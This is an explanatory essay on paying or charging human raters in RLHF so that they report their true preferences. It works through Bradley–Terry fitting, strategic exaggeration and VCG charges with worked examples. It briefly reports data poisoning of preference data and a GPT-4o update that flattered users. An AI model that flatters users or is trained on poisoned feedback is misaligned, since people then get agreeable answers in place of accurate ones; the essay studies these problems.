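# Paying or taxing human raters so that they report their true preferences in AI training

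## How human ratings train a model and why a rater might misreport

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides how to use the ratings. It collects many such choices and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones people picked. A rater is anyone who supplies these judgements, whether a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user.

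The method depends on raters reporting what they really think, but they do not always have a reason to. Raters who care how the model turns out may gain by exaggerating, while those who do not care can save effort by guessing. Economists and computer scientists have proposed correcting both problems by charging raters for the effect of their ratings on other people or by paying them according to the quality of their answers.

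### From a comparison to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the procedure into three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. The developer then collects people's preferences between answers and uses them to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a numerical score for how good it is. Finally, the developer samples new answers from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers.

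RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can check the result. Human preferences matter most for style, tone and other qualities that are hard to quantify. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checkers as alternative sources of comparisons. Untrue ratings are therefore mainly a problem for questions of taste and value, where the developer has no correct answers to check them against.

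In the usual set-up, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the rater sees one query with two candidate answers and chooses between them. The rater gives no number, but the reward model has to produce one. The link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater picks A is

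P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A's chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 95% if A leads by 3. The formula depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' observed choices most probable under this formula. For example, if 73 of 100 raters pick answer A over answer B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 0.99.

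In the last step the developer maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that the penalty guards against exploiting the reward model's errors, since training without it can yield poor answers that happen to score well. The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the weight on the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, both start out equally likely, and λ is 0.5. If A scores 0.99 higher than B, the trained model answers A 88% of the time.

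Now let ten of the 73 raters who prefer A report B instead. The count for A falls to 63 and the gap to 0.53, and the trained model answers A only 74% of the time. Ten false reports in a hundred have shifted its behaviour by about fourteen percentage points. (The numbers are invented for illustration. A real reward model also carries what it has learned over to answers that nobody rated, so a false report on one pair can affect others.)

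Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly. This changes little here, because the training objective contains the same formula. Either way, the developer is using an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many raters' reports into one training target. Rawat points out that pooling everyone's comparisons and fitting one set of scores is itself such a rule. It can give raters who disagree a reason to report strategically, and it does not recover a neutral "human preference".

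### Who the raters are and what they have at stake

Paid contract workers are one large group of raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 states that the company engages crowd workers through data work platforms for preference selection and other tasks. Users are another group of raters. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that the company draws on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks they leave on ChatGPT's answers. Volunteers have also rated answers for open research projects.

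Raters have quite different motives. A contract worker is paid for the task and may never use the finished model, so the obvious temptation is to work fast. A user will keep using the model and wants it to suit them. A volunteer is unpaid and presumably takes part because they care about the outcome, which would also tempt them to exaggerate.

The division is not strict, because people can care about a model they will never use. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, calls a preference "nosy" when it concerns what other people receive. A contract worker might not want anyone to get bomb-making instructions, or might want the model to treat a political party more kindly. That worker has a stake in the result even though they personally receive only their pay. A developer who assumes that paid raters are indifferent could be wrong on the topics where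 opinions are strongest.

Truthful ratings can also make a bad training target. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In an early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check, and it noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Nothing in this account suggests that users lied. They seem to have liked the answers they rated highly, so paying them to report honestly would not have helped.

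### Strategic, careless and malicious ratings

Ratings that do differ from the rater's true preference come from at least three sources, and it matters which one a developer is facing.

Strategic feedback comes from a rater who wants to move the model towards their own preference. The false reports all push the model in the same direction, as in the example of the ten raters who switched from A to B. The harm can be out of proportion to the number of strategic raters. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, under one published aggregation method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case wipe out nearly all the value of the trained model.

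Careless feedback comes from a rater who saves effort. Suppose that 30 of the 100 raters flip a coin, and that the other 70 split 73 to 27 as before. About 66 choices will then favour A, and the fitted gap falls from 0.99 to 0.67. The ranking survives but the reward model understates how much people prefer A. Recruiting more raters of the same kind does not cure this, though a developer who knew the share of guessers could correct for it. Shortcuts other than coin-flipping do worse damage. A rater who always picks the longer answer teaches the reward model that length is good. (Lambert mentions length bias as a known complication of RLHF, but careless raters are only one possible cause of it.)

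A tired rater's mistakes are hard to classify as either carelessness or honest error. *Aggregation* warns that the quality of ratings may fall over a long session, and compares this with evidence that doctors' prescribing patterns shift during the day. A bonus can persuade a rater to read an answer properly, but it is less clear that it can restore the judgement of someone who has been reading answers for seven hours. A shorter session might be the better remedy.

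A malicious rater sets out to corrupt the model. Computer scientists call the deliberate planting of false training data "data poisoning", and *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies the case where the data are human comparisons. A malicious rater differs from a strategic one in motive. A strategic rater wants a model they consider better and will weigh that against a charge. An attacker may work for somebody with a large budget, or may value the damage itself, so a charge that deters ordinary raters could seem modest to them. The payment schemes in the literature mainly concern strategic and careless raters.

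### Utility, truthful reporting and willingness to take part

To work out whether a payment would change a rater's report, economists need some measure of what the rater is after. The standard one, which *Aggregation* sets out, is

utility = value of the outcome to the person − money the person pays

Here the outcome is the trained model, and a bonus counts as a negative payment. Suppose a user who likes short answers gets a model worth $5 to her by rating truthfully and one worth $8 by exaggerating her dislike of long answers. Without payments, she gains $3 by exaggerating. If she must also pay $4 more for the exaggerated report than for the truthful one, exaggerating leaves her $1 worse off than rating truthfully.

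The formula assumes that a rater can value the difference between two models in dollars, and that a dollar is worth the same to her however much she has already paid. These assumptions seem harmless for answer length, but they are much stronger for a rater who objects to how a model treats their religion.

In the example, the right charge depended on how far her report moved the model, which depended on everyone else's reports. A scheme is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if reporting truthfully is each rater's best choice, whatever the others report. Raters then don't have to guess what others will do or trust them to be honest.

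The second-price auction is the textbook example of a payment rule that gives people no reason to misreport. Four people submit sealed bids of 2, 6, 4 and 1 for one item. The bidder at 6 wins and pays the second-highest bid, 4. If the item is worth 6 to her, she gains 2. Any other bid above 4 would have won at the same price, and any bid below 4 would have lost her the item. The person who values it at 4 could have won only by bidding more than 6, and would then have paid 6 for something worth 4. Neither can do better than bidding their true value, and the same is true for any set of rival bids, because a person's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do. The price also equals the loss that the winner's presence causes the others, since without her the item would have gone to the person who values it at 4. This makes it the simplest case of a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves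 (VCG) payment, which charges each person the loss that their report causes everyone else.

Economists often use a separate term, strategyproof, for rules under which nobody gains by misreporting, even without payments. A developer can also try to choose an aggregation rule for ratings that has this property, so that raters gain nothing by lying and no penalty is needed.

A truthful scheme also has to attract raters. Individual rationality is the condition that a person should not expect to end up worse off by taking part. Suppose the user above would get a model worth $4 to her if she left the rating to others, and one worth $5 if she joined and rated truthfully. She would be willing to join for a charge of 50 cents but not for $2, even if truthful rating were her best choice after joining in both cases. Contract workers require more because they expect the developer to pay them, so a scheme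 with deductions has to leave them with at least what they could earn elsewhere.

### The Battling Influencers Game

*The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how far raters would misreport if nothing discouraged them, using a simple mathematical model. Each player (here, a rater) has a true position, which can be pictured as a point on a line, such as how cautious the AI model should be or how far left or right it should lean. Each player reports a position, true or not, within fixed limits. The developer's procedure combines the reports into a weighted sum. Each player wants that sum to be as close as possible to their true position, and their loss is the squared distance between the two.

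In a simple example, two raters with equal weight report positions on a scale from 0 to 6, and the model ends up at the average of their reports. One rater's true position is below 3 and the other's is above it. If both start by telling the truth, the average lies between their positions, so the lower rater does better by reporting a lower number, and the upper rater responds by reporting a higher one. They stop only when they reach 0 and 6. The model then ends up at 3, and neither rater can gain by changing their report.

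That result is the same for any two raters on opposite sides of the midpoint. If the aim is to match the average of their true positions, raters at 2.9 and 5.9 should get a model at 4.4, and raters at 0.1 and 3.1 should get one at 1.6. In both cases the raters report 0 and 6, and the developer trains a model at 3. The reports show only which side of the midpoint each rater is on.

A rater who leans low may even have to report a position on the high side. If both raters' true positions lie below the midpoint, the one nearer to the middle gets exactly what they want. For example, if that rater's true position is 2 and the other exaggerates all the way to 0, the first must report 4, which is above the midpoint, to bring the average to 2.

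Wu and colleagues then tested whether the argument carries over to training on comparisons, where raters never state a position. They simulated two raters with true positions of −0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each rater labelled 10,000 random pairs of answers, favouring the answer nearer to their own position, with Bradley–Terry noise. A standard fitting procedure pooled all 20,000 labels and estimated one position for the model. A rater misreported by labelling the pairs as though they held a different position. For instance, a rater truly at −0.1 slightly favours an answer at 0.1 over one at −0.4, but would favour the answer at −0.4 when pretending to be at −0.536.

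The two raters took turns to relabel their own pairs in whatever way brought the model closest to their true position.

| Round | Who changes | Rater 1 labels as if at | Rater 2 labels as if at | Model ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody (both truthful) | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.103 |
| 1 | rater 1 | −0.536 | 0.3 | −0.101 |
| 2 | rater 2 | −0.536 | 1 | 0.209 |
| 3 | rater 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.024 |

In round 1, the first rater gets almost exactly the model they want. In round 2, the second rater moves the model back toward 0.3 but reaches the end of the scale before getting it there. In round 3, the first rater reaches the other end of the scale. Both would like to give more extreme ratings but can't, so the process stops.

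The reports have moved a long way from the truth, but the model has moved by only 0.079. The first rater is better off than if both had been honest, because the model is now 0.124 from that rater's true position instead of 0.203. The second is worse off, with the distance up from 0.197 to 0.276. Misreporting therefore doesn't hurt everyone, and the first rater would have no reason to agree to mutual honesty. The outcome also depends heavily on the limits the developer chose for the scale. Under the same formulas, and treating the model as a plain average, a scale from −1 to 3 would have let the second rater win outright, with the model at 0.3.

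Wu and colleagues prove a general theorem for any number of players. The game always has at least one Nash equilibrium, a set of reports from which no player can gain by changing their own report alone. If all true positions differ, at most one player's equilibrium report lies strictly inside the allowed range, and everyone else exaggerates to the limit. This is because a player who is not at the limit could shift the model a little in either direction. If they gain nothing by doing so, the model must already match their true position. Since the model can't match two different positions, this can be true of only one player.

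The theorem is about players who calculate perfectly, and the simulation's two players are programs, so neither involved people. The results show that raters gain by exaggerating under certain assumptions, and how much this should worry a developer depends on those assumptions.

One assumption is that the players know the aggregation rule, everyone's weight in it and everyone's true position. The simulation relaxes the last part, since each rater needs to see only the other's current labels and the resulting model. But its first rater can also rerun the whole training procedure to search for the best lie, and can relabel 10,000 pairs after seeing the result. A contract worker on a data platform or a user clicking a thumbs-up is unlikely to be able to do any of this. But crude exaggeration takes much less knowledge than optimal exaggeration. In a variant of the game, the players have no target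 point and simply want to move the model as far as possible in their own direction. The most extreme report is then best whatever the others do, so lying is the dominant strategy, the opposite of what DSIC requires. A player needs to know only whether their own reports push the model towards them or away.

The assumption that seems to me to carry most weight is that lying costs nothing.

The players' loss depends only on their distance from the model, and leaves out time spent, discomfort and the risk of losing the job. This hardly matters with two raters, because each can move the model a long way. With a thousand equally weighted raters on a scale from −1 to 1, a single rater can move the average by at most 0.002. Under the theorem, nearly all of them still report an end of the scale, because lying gains them a little and has no downside. But a small reluctance to lie would be enough to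 keep many of them honest. Large pools of raters may therefore be safer than the theorem implies, unless raters act as a group or a few of them carry most of the weight on some topic.

Wu and colleagues leave the design of rules that remove the incentive to exaggerate to future work. One way is to add the missing term to the players' loss, so that it penalizes a player for a misleading report. The question is then whether money can remove the gain from misreporting, and at what cost.

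## The case for charging raters for their effect on others

Charging raters for how their reports affect everyone else can discourage misreporting. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, which is like the price in a second-price auction. The method works without anyone having to detect lies. Honest raters pay too, and the amount depends on how far their reports moved the model and how much the other raters minded the change.

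Most of the paper concerns other ways to handle raters who disagree, such as fitting a separate reward model to each of them. The charge is for cases where everyone has to share one model. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency that regulates large models could impose it "via taxing", or that a company such as OpenAI could make personalized negative payments to its raters. They acknowledge that most RLHF systems don't charge raters this way. They don't say how much a rater would owe or who would receive the money, and both questions are difficult.

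### How the charge works

Raters in this scheme report a probability for each answer instead of just picking a winner. A rater who slightly prefers the first of two answers might report (0.6, 0.4). The developer needs these probabilities to calculate how far the final result is from what each rater wanted.

Park and colleagues first show how a rater could manipulate the result if there were no charge. One rater assigns two answers the probabilities (0.6, 0.4), and all the others assign them (0.2, 0.8). For each answer, the developer takes the lowest probability that anyone reported, then rescales the two figures to sum to one. If everyone is honest, the lowest figures are 0.2 and 0.4, and the result is (1/3, 2/3). If the lone rater instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest figures become 0.2 and 2/15. These rescale to (0.6, 0.4), exactly the result the lone rater wanted, however many others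 disagree.

This depends largely on the aggregation rule. Taking the minimum lets one rater lower an answer's score, whether there is one other rater or 99. If the developer instead took a plain average of 100 raters, the first answer would get 20.4% if the lone rater reported honestly and 20.8% if that rater gave the most extreme report possible.

To remove the incentive, Park and colleagues write each rater's utility for a question as

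u_i = −d(p_i, A) − c_i

Here p_i is the rater's true opinion, A is the combined result, d is a measure of the distance between them, and c_i is the charge. The developer sees only the reports, P_1 to P_N, and chooses the A that makes the sum of all the distances d(P_j, A) as small as possible. The charge for rater i is then

c_i = Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, A) − min_q Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, q)

The first sum is the total distance between the result and what the other raters reported. The second is the smallest that distance could have been if the developer had ignored rater i. The difference is the loss that rater i caused the others.

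In the version of 30 April 2024, the printed formula has P_i, the rater's own report, inside both sums. This looks like a misprint, because the general VCG formula just before it and the proof in the appendix both use the other raters' reports. Implemented literally, the printed formula would charge raters for differing from the result, which would give them a reason to hide their disagreement.

With the correct charge, the scheme is DSIC and its result minimizes the raters' total distance from it (Theorem 5.1 of the paper). The proof is the standard one for VCG. A rater's own loss plus the charge equals the rater's true distance from the result plus everyone else's reported distances, minus an amount the rater cannot influence. The developer minimizes the sum of the reported distances. If the rater tells the truth, that sum equals the rater's loss plus the charge, apart from the fixed amount,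 so the developer already finds the best possible result for the rater. Lying would make the developer minimize a different sum, which cannot give the rater a better result.

The argument holds even if other raters are dishonest, but it assumes that raters act alone, so collusion and false identities need to be addressed separately. Experiments are also needed to test whether people recognize that reporting truthfully is their best choice.

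Another theorem matches aggregation rules to measures of distance between a rater's opinion and the result. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how one probability distribution differs from another, with the rater's opinion as its first argument, the matching rule is the plain average of the reports. A developer who picks an aggregation rule therefore also assumes something about how much raters mind a result that differs from their opinion by a given amount, and the guarantee holds only if that assumption is right.

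Park and colleagues define the loss one question at a time. But a report can also affect the model's answers to other questions, and a charge based on the original question would miss any harm there. Their experiments fit reward models to people's judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, but none includes a charge, so they don't help with this problem.

### A worked example with three raters

Suppose three raters have true positions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each one's loss is the squared distance between their position and the model's, and the developer sets the model at the mean of the reports, which minimizes the total loss. (This example and all the figures drawn from it are illustrative arithmetic and do not come from Park and colleagues.)

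If all three raters are honest, the model ends up at 0.5. To find each rater's charge, the developer works out where the model would have ended up without that rater and compares the other two raters' losses there with their losses at 0.5.

| Rater's position | Model without this rater | Others' loss with the model at 0.5 | Others' loss without this rater | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
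| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.080 |

The rater at 0.9 pays the largest charge. The next table shows what happens to this rater under different reports when the other two report honestly.

| Report | Model | Own loss | Charge | Loss plus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.360 | 0.000 | 0.360 |
| 0.7 | 0.433 | 0.218 | 0.036 | 0.253 |
| 0.9 (truth) | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.240 |
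| 1.0 | 0.533 | 0.134 | 0.109 | 0.243 |

Without a charge, reporting 1 would cut the rater's loss from 0.160 to 0.134. With the charge, the same lie raises the rater's combined loss and charge from 0.240 to 0.243. Understating also raises the total, because the rater saves less on the charge than they lose from a worse model. Truthful reporting is still best if the other two raters lie. For example, if both report 0, the total for the rater at 0.9 is 0.540 when telling the truth and 0.543 when reporting 1.

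Under the misprinted formula, by contrast, this rater would do best to report 0.5.

All three raters also prefer taking part to staying out. If the rater at 0.9 stayed out, the model would settle at 0.3 and that rater's loss would be 0.360, against 0.240 for joining and paying the charge. The raters at 0.2 and 0.4 also gain by joining, though the rater at 0.4 gains less than 0.01. The VCG charge never leaves a rater worse off for joining, because a rater can always avoid it by giving a report that leaves the model where the others would have put it. The calculation leaves out the time that rating takes.

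The rater at 0.9 pays sixteen times as much as the rater at 0.4, though both told the truth. With squared losses, the charge rises with the square of a person's distance from the average, so people with unusual views pay the most for stating them honestly. These people also move the model the furthest, which is a reason to charge them more, but that may not persuade members of a religious minority who have to pay the developer for giving their opinion of how a model treats their religion.

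The charge is less useful when there are many raters. Suppose a thousand raters submit reports that average 0.5, and one whose true preference is 0.9 considers reporting 1. Lying would improve the outcome for that rater by 0.00008 but raise the charge by 0.00009. Telling the truth is still the better choice, but the difference is tiny, and collecting the charge could easily cost more than the harm it prevents. The scheme is most useful when a few raters have a large influence on the result.

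### When money and preferences are on different scales

The utility formula subtracts an amount of money from a distance between opinions, so the two must be in the same unit. This requires an exchange rate, such as one dollar for each unit of squared distance. The theorem assumes that the same rate is right for every rater.

Suppose the rater at 0.9 cares half as much as the developer assumes, so that the rater's loss in money is half the squared distance. The charge stays the same. The rater now does best by reporting 0.66, which puts the model at 0.42, because moving it from there to 0.5 would add more to the charge than it would take off the rater's loss. The table shows how this rater's best report changes with how much the rater cares, if the raters at 0.2 and 0.4 report honestly and care as much as the developer assumes.

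| How much the rater at 0.9 cares, relative to the assumption | Best report | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Half as much | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| As much | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Twice as much | 1.00 | 0.53 |

A rater who doesn't care at all should report 0.3, the average of the other two, because this brings the charge to zero. This is a problem for a developer who hires contract workers to hear a range of views. A worker with no stake in the model would do best to guess what everyone else will say, and reading the answers carefully would help only to the extent that it improved the guess. Anyone who cares over about 27% more than the developer assumes will instead report 1, the same lie as before.

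The charge can be partly defended even when it leads a rater to report falsely. When the rater at 0.9 cares half as much as assumed and reports 0.66, the model lands at 0.42, which minimizes the three raters' total loss when that rater's loss counts for half. This is the right position for the model if money is the right measure of how much people care. If all three raters care half as much as assumed, they can settle on reports of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.70, where none of them gains by changing their own report. The model then stays at 0.5, which again minimizes their total loss.

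Raters now have to work out what the others will report, and the main attraction of a DSIC scheme was that they wouldn't have to. The developer also gets a misleading record of their opinions, in which the three raters seem half as far apart as they are.

In response, the developer could ask raters what the outcomes are worth to them in money. In the original form of VCG, each participant names an amount for every possible outcome, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total. In the example, the rater would report a position of 0.9 and a strength of one half. The developer would set the model at 0.42 and charge the rater about 0.03, and reporting truthfully would again be the rater's best choice.

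Charging raters this way requires them to put a dollar figure on every model that the developer might train, which few people could do with any confidence. It also gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose that the rater at 0.9 feels no more strongly than the others but is rich enough for a dollar to matter half as much. That rater's honest valuations in dollars are twice as high, so the model moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and the rater's charge rises from 0.08 to 0.18. The others get a model they like less, and the extra payment goes to the developer unless the developer passes it on. Economists often accept this weighting by wealth when they allocate radio spectrum or electricity, but it is harder to accept when it affects how a widely used model answers moral or political questions.

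### Learning values from comparisons

Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, try to avoid asking participants for dollar amounts. In their application, a grid operator pays households for the inconvenience of shifting or reducing their electricity use at certain times. A household would struggle to put a dollar figure on a colder living room, but it can say which of two schedules it prefers.

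The operator asks each household to make a fixed number of these comparisons, choosing the pairs that reveal the most. It fits a cost function to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, as a developer does when fitting a reward model. It then picks the allocation with the lowest estimated total cost and calculates VCG payments from the estimates. The operator estimates each household's costs from that household's answers alone, so no household can change the estimates for the others, a condition VCG depends on.

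Because the estimates contain errors, answering truthfully is only approximately a household's best strategy. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a household's gain from false answers cannot exceed a bound that is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. Asking four times as many questions would roughly halve the bound. Similar bounds apply to the loss an honest household might suffer by taking part and to the shortfall from the best possible allocation.

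They also ran a simulation in which a household answers as though its cost parameters were higher or lower than they are. The true values lay between 0.1 and 0.5 dollars per squared kilowatt-hour, and each household answered 1,000 comparisons. Under a rule that simply pays households the costs implied by their answers, overstating the parameters by 0.2 raised the household's utility by up to 0.22. Under VCG, the largest gain from any of the four lies they tried was 0.03. When the operator asked only a few questions, lying could still benefit the household. A thousand comparisons is a lot to ask of a household, though a contract worker might complete that many during a job.

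In a version with repeated rounds, the operator pays households a fixed amount for answering questions, regardless of their answers, and makes VCG payments only when it implements an allocation. A developer could do the same by paying raters a flat wage and charging them separately for their influence on the model.

The exchange rate is still a problem. The Bradley–Terry formula can include a number for how consistently a person chooses the option they prefer. Someone who cares a great deal but chooses erratically can produce the same pattern of answers as someone who cares little but chooses consistently. Landolt and colleagues assume that the operator knows this number for every household. Without it, the comparisons would not determine the size of anyone's costs in dollars. One remedy might be to include payments in the comparisons, for example by asking whether a person would take the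 less convenient schedule with two dollars added. Their formula allows such offers, but the algorithm pays the same for both options during questioning, so the answers don't show how much a dollar is worth to the person.

In RLHF, a further difficulty is that raters don't directly compare the outcomes they might have to live with, as a household does when it compares two schedules. A rater compares two answers to one question, and inferring what a whole model is worth to them from that comparison takes many steps.

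### Groups that buy a shared model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply VCG to the trained model itself. In their setting, groups of customers pay, rather than workers the developer hires to rate answers. These groups, such as departments in a company or hospitals in a city, want a shared model and split the cost of training it. A department that already expects a bill may not object if the amount depends on its influence.

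Each group reports its size and a reward model that gives every possible answer a value. The group's benefit is the average value of the answers the trained model produces, multiplied by its number of members. The developer trains the model to maximize the sum of these benefits minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, much as in ordinary RLHF.

Sun and colleagues first show that honesty is usually a poor strategy without payments. By Theorem 4.2, a group that prefers some answers to others but places at least a little value on all of them can always do strictly better by understating the value of its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report. A group that already values some answer at zero cannot push that value lower, but by Theorem 4.3 it can usually gain by misreporting the value of an answer in the middle of its ranking. This result depends on a technical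 condition, which Sun and colleagues argue is very likely to hold. An exception is a group that values one of two answers at 1 and the other at 0, which can exaggerate only its size.

In a small example, again with invented numbers, two groups of one member each share a model that starts out equally likely to give answer A or answer B. The penalty is the KL divergence with a weight of 0.5. The first group values A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, while the second values A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. If both report these values honestly, the trained model answers A 60% of the time, which is worth 0.539 to the first group. If the first group instead claims to value A at 1 and B at 0, the model answers A 83% of the time, which is worth 0.633 to that group.

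Ordinary VCG does not quite fit this setting because the developer's objective includes the penalty as well as the groups' benefits. Sun and colleagues therefore include the penalty when they calculate each group's charge. The charge is the best score the developer could have achieved for everyone else minus the score everyone else actually gets, with the penalty counted in both scores. A group pays for the harm it does to the others and for the extra distance it puts between the trained model and its starting point. In the example, exaggerating instead of reporting honestly raises the first group's payment from 0.039 to 0.197 and lowers its net benefit from 0.500 to 0.436.

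Sun and colleagues prove that, for each group, reporting its values and size truthfully is a dominant strategy. No honest group ends up with a negative net benefit, and no group receives money.

They also prove that a developer has little choice about the charge. For common penalties, including KL divergence, any two payment rules that make truthful reporting a dominant strategy can differ only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. Among truthful rules that never pay a group, none ever charges less than this one. A developer who finds the charges too high can offer rebates that do not depend on the group's own report, change how it trains the model, or give up the guarantee of truthful reporting.

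Another of their theorems allows for measurement error. If the developer's version of each group's reward model is off by at most ε for every answer, a group can gain at most 2ε per member by misreporting its values. For a group of seven and an error of 0.01, that limit is 0.14, while the maximum possible benefit is 7. But the error must stay within ε for every possible answer. A reward model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about unusual answers, and a single large error is enough to weaken the guarantee.

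For their main experiments, Sun and colleagues used Llama-2 7B, a small open language model. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and another wanted funny ones. In a second, one group cared about how faithful a summary was and the other about its general quality. They trained a separate model for each goal, mixed the models, and let the developer choose among the mixtures, which avoided a full training run for every report. They then had a group lie by overstating its size or by exaggerating how much its values differed from the other group's. Both lies could get the group a model it liked better, but the charge cancelled the gain in every case.

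In one of the appendix's three-group cases, a group of 4 cared about helpfulness, a group of 5 about harmlessness and a group of 3 about humour. The table shows what happened when the helpfulness group reported different sizes.

| Reported size (true size 4) | Benefit to the group | Charge | Net benefit | Total benefit to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
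| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Without the charge, the group could nearly quadruple its benefit by claiming to have twelve members, but the total for all three groups would fall from 6.94 to 4.00. The charge turned the group's gain into a heavy loss. Claiming six members made no difference, because the developer still chose the same model from its menu. In this example, reporting its true size was therefore one of the group's best options, but not the only one.

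In a separate simulation, five groups had random preferences over ten answers, and one group shifted some of its reported value from its least preferred answer to its most preferred. Over 100,000 samples, a shift of 0.1 raised that group's average benefit by about 0.018 before subtracting the charge, but lowered its average net benefit by about 0.006.

These experiments are better evidence of raters' incentive to lie than of whether the charge removes it. The theorem already guarantees that raters do at least as well by telling the truth as by lying when the developer picks the best model from a fixed set, so the results with the charge could hardly have come out differently. No person or organization had to decide what to report in the experiments.

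The exchange rate between reward and dollars is a problem here too. Sun and colleagues put every group's reward model on a standard scale and multiply by the number of members, so a department whose members care little about the trained model counts for as much per person as one whose members care a lot. If the charge is in real dollars, the indifferent department would benefit from understating its size. The developer would then learn something about willingness to pay but get the headcount wrong.

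Calculating the charges also takes a lot of computation. The developer has to know what model it would have trained without each group, which means one additional training run per group. This might be tolerable for five hospitals, but it is impractical for a thousand individual raters. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can search among the intermediate versions it saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees that reporting truthfully is each group's best strategy. Or it can do the additional runs but stop them early, which keeps the guarantee, but some charges may turn out negative, so the developer would owe those groups money.

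### What happens to the money

In the three-rater example, the developer collects 0.045 + 0.005 + 0.080 = 0.13. The raters get the same model as if they had all reported honestly without being charged, but together they are 0.13 poorer. A natural response would be to refund the money.

The simplest way to refund the money is to split it equally among the three raters, but this revives the incentive to lie. If the rater at 0.9 reports 1, the total that the developer collects rises from 0.130 to 0.173, and that rater gets back a third of the increase. After the refund, the rater's burden is 0.197 if they report honestly and 0.186 if they lie. The charge was only just large enough to deter the lie, and the refund cancels part of it.

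A refund is safe only if a rater cannot influence their own share. In this example, the developer can meet that condition by giving each rater one sixth of the squared gap between the other two raters' reports. The refunds are about 0.042, 0.082 and 0.007 for the raters at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, which add up to exactly 0.13, the total charge. The refunds equal the total charge for any other set of reports too, so the developer keeps nothing. The rater at 0.4 gains a net 0.077 or so, nearly all of it from the rater at 0.9.

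This solution depends on the squared losses and on having at least three raters. To see why two aren't enough, suppose each rater can report 0 or 1 and the model goes to the average. If they agree, neither owes anything. If they disagree, each has moved the model by half a unit and owes 0.25, so the developer collects 0.5. A safe refund to each rater can depend only on the other's report. The developer must refund exactly what it collects, so the refunds must total 0 across the two cases where the raters agree and 1 across the two cases where they disagree. But this is impossible because both totals contain the same four amounts: each rater's refund when the other reports 0 and when the other reports 1.

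The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that if people's preferences can take any form, no scheme can make truth-telling a dominant strategy, choose the outcome with the highest total value and always return all the money. Landolt and colleagues list this weakness, called a lack of budget balance, among the known limitations of VCG. In their setting the operator pays the households, so it can end up with a loss.

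A developer that keeps the charges has a questionable incentive. With squared losses and honest reports, the total charge equals the sample variance of the raters' positions, so the developer earns the most from questions on which raters disagree the most. A tax agency could avoid this by sending the revenue to the general budget. Raters would get back only a negligible share of what they paid, so as a group they would still lose money.

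The developer could instead pay every rater a flat fee in advance. The fee doesn't depend on what a rater reports, so reporting truthfully is still the best choice. In the three-rater example the largest possible charge is 2/9, or about 0.22, and a fee of that size would ensure that no rater ever owed money. The developer would pay out 0.67 in fees and take back 0.13 in charges, so three honest reports would cost it about 0.54.

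## The case for paying raters by the quality of their answers

Charging raters for influence makes sense when they care how the model turns out. Many contract workers have little stake in that, and when they are paid a flat fee per comparison, they earn more per hour by reading less. On this view, the problem is low effort, and the solution is to pay more for careful work.

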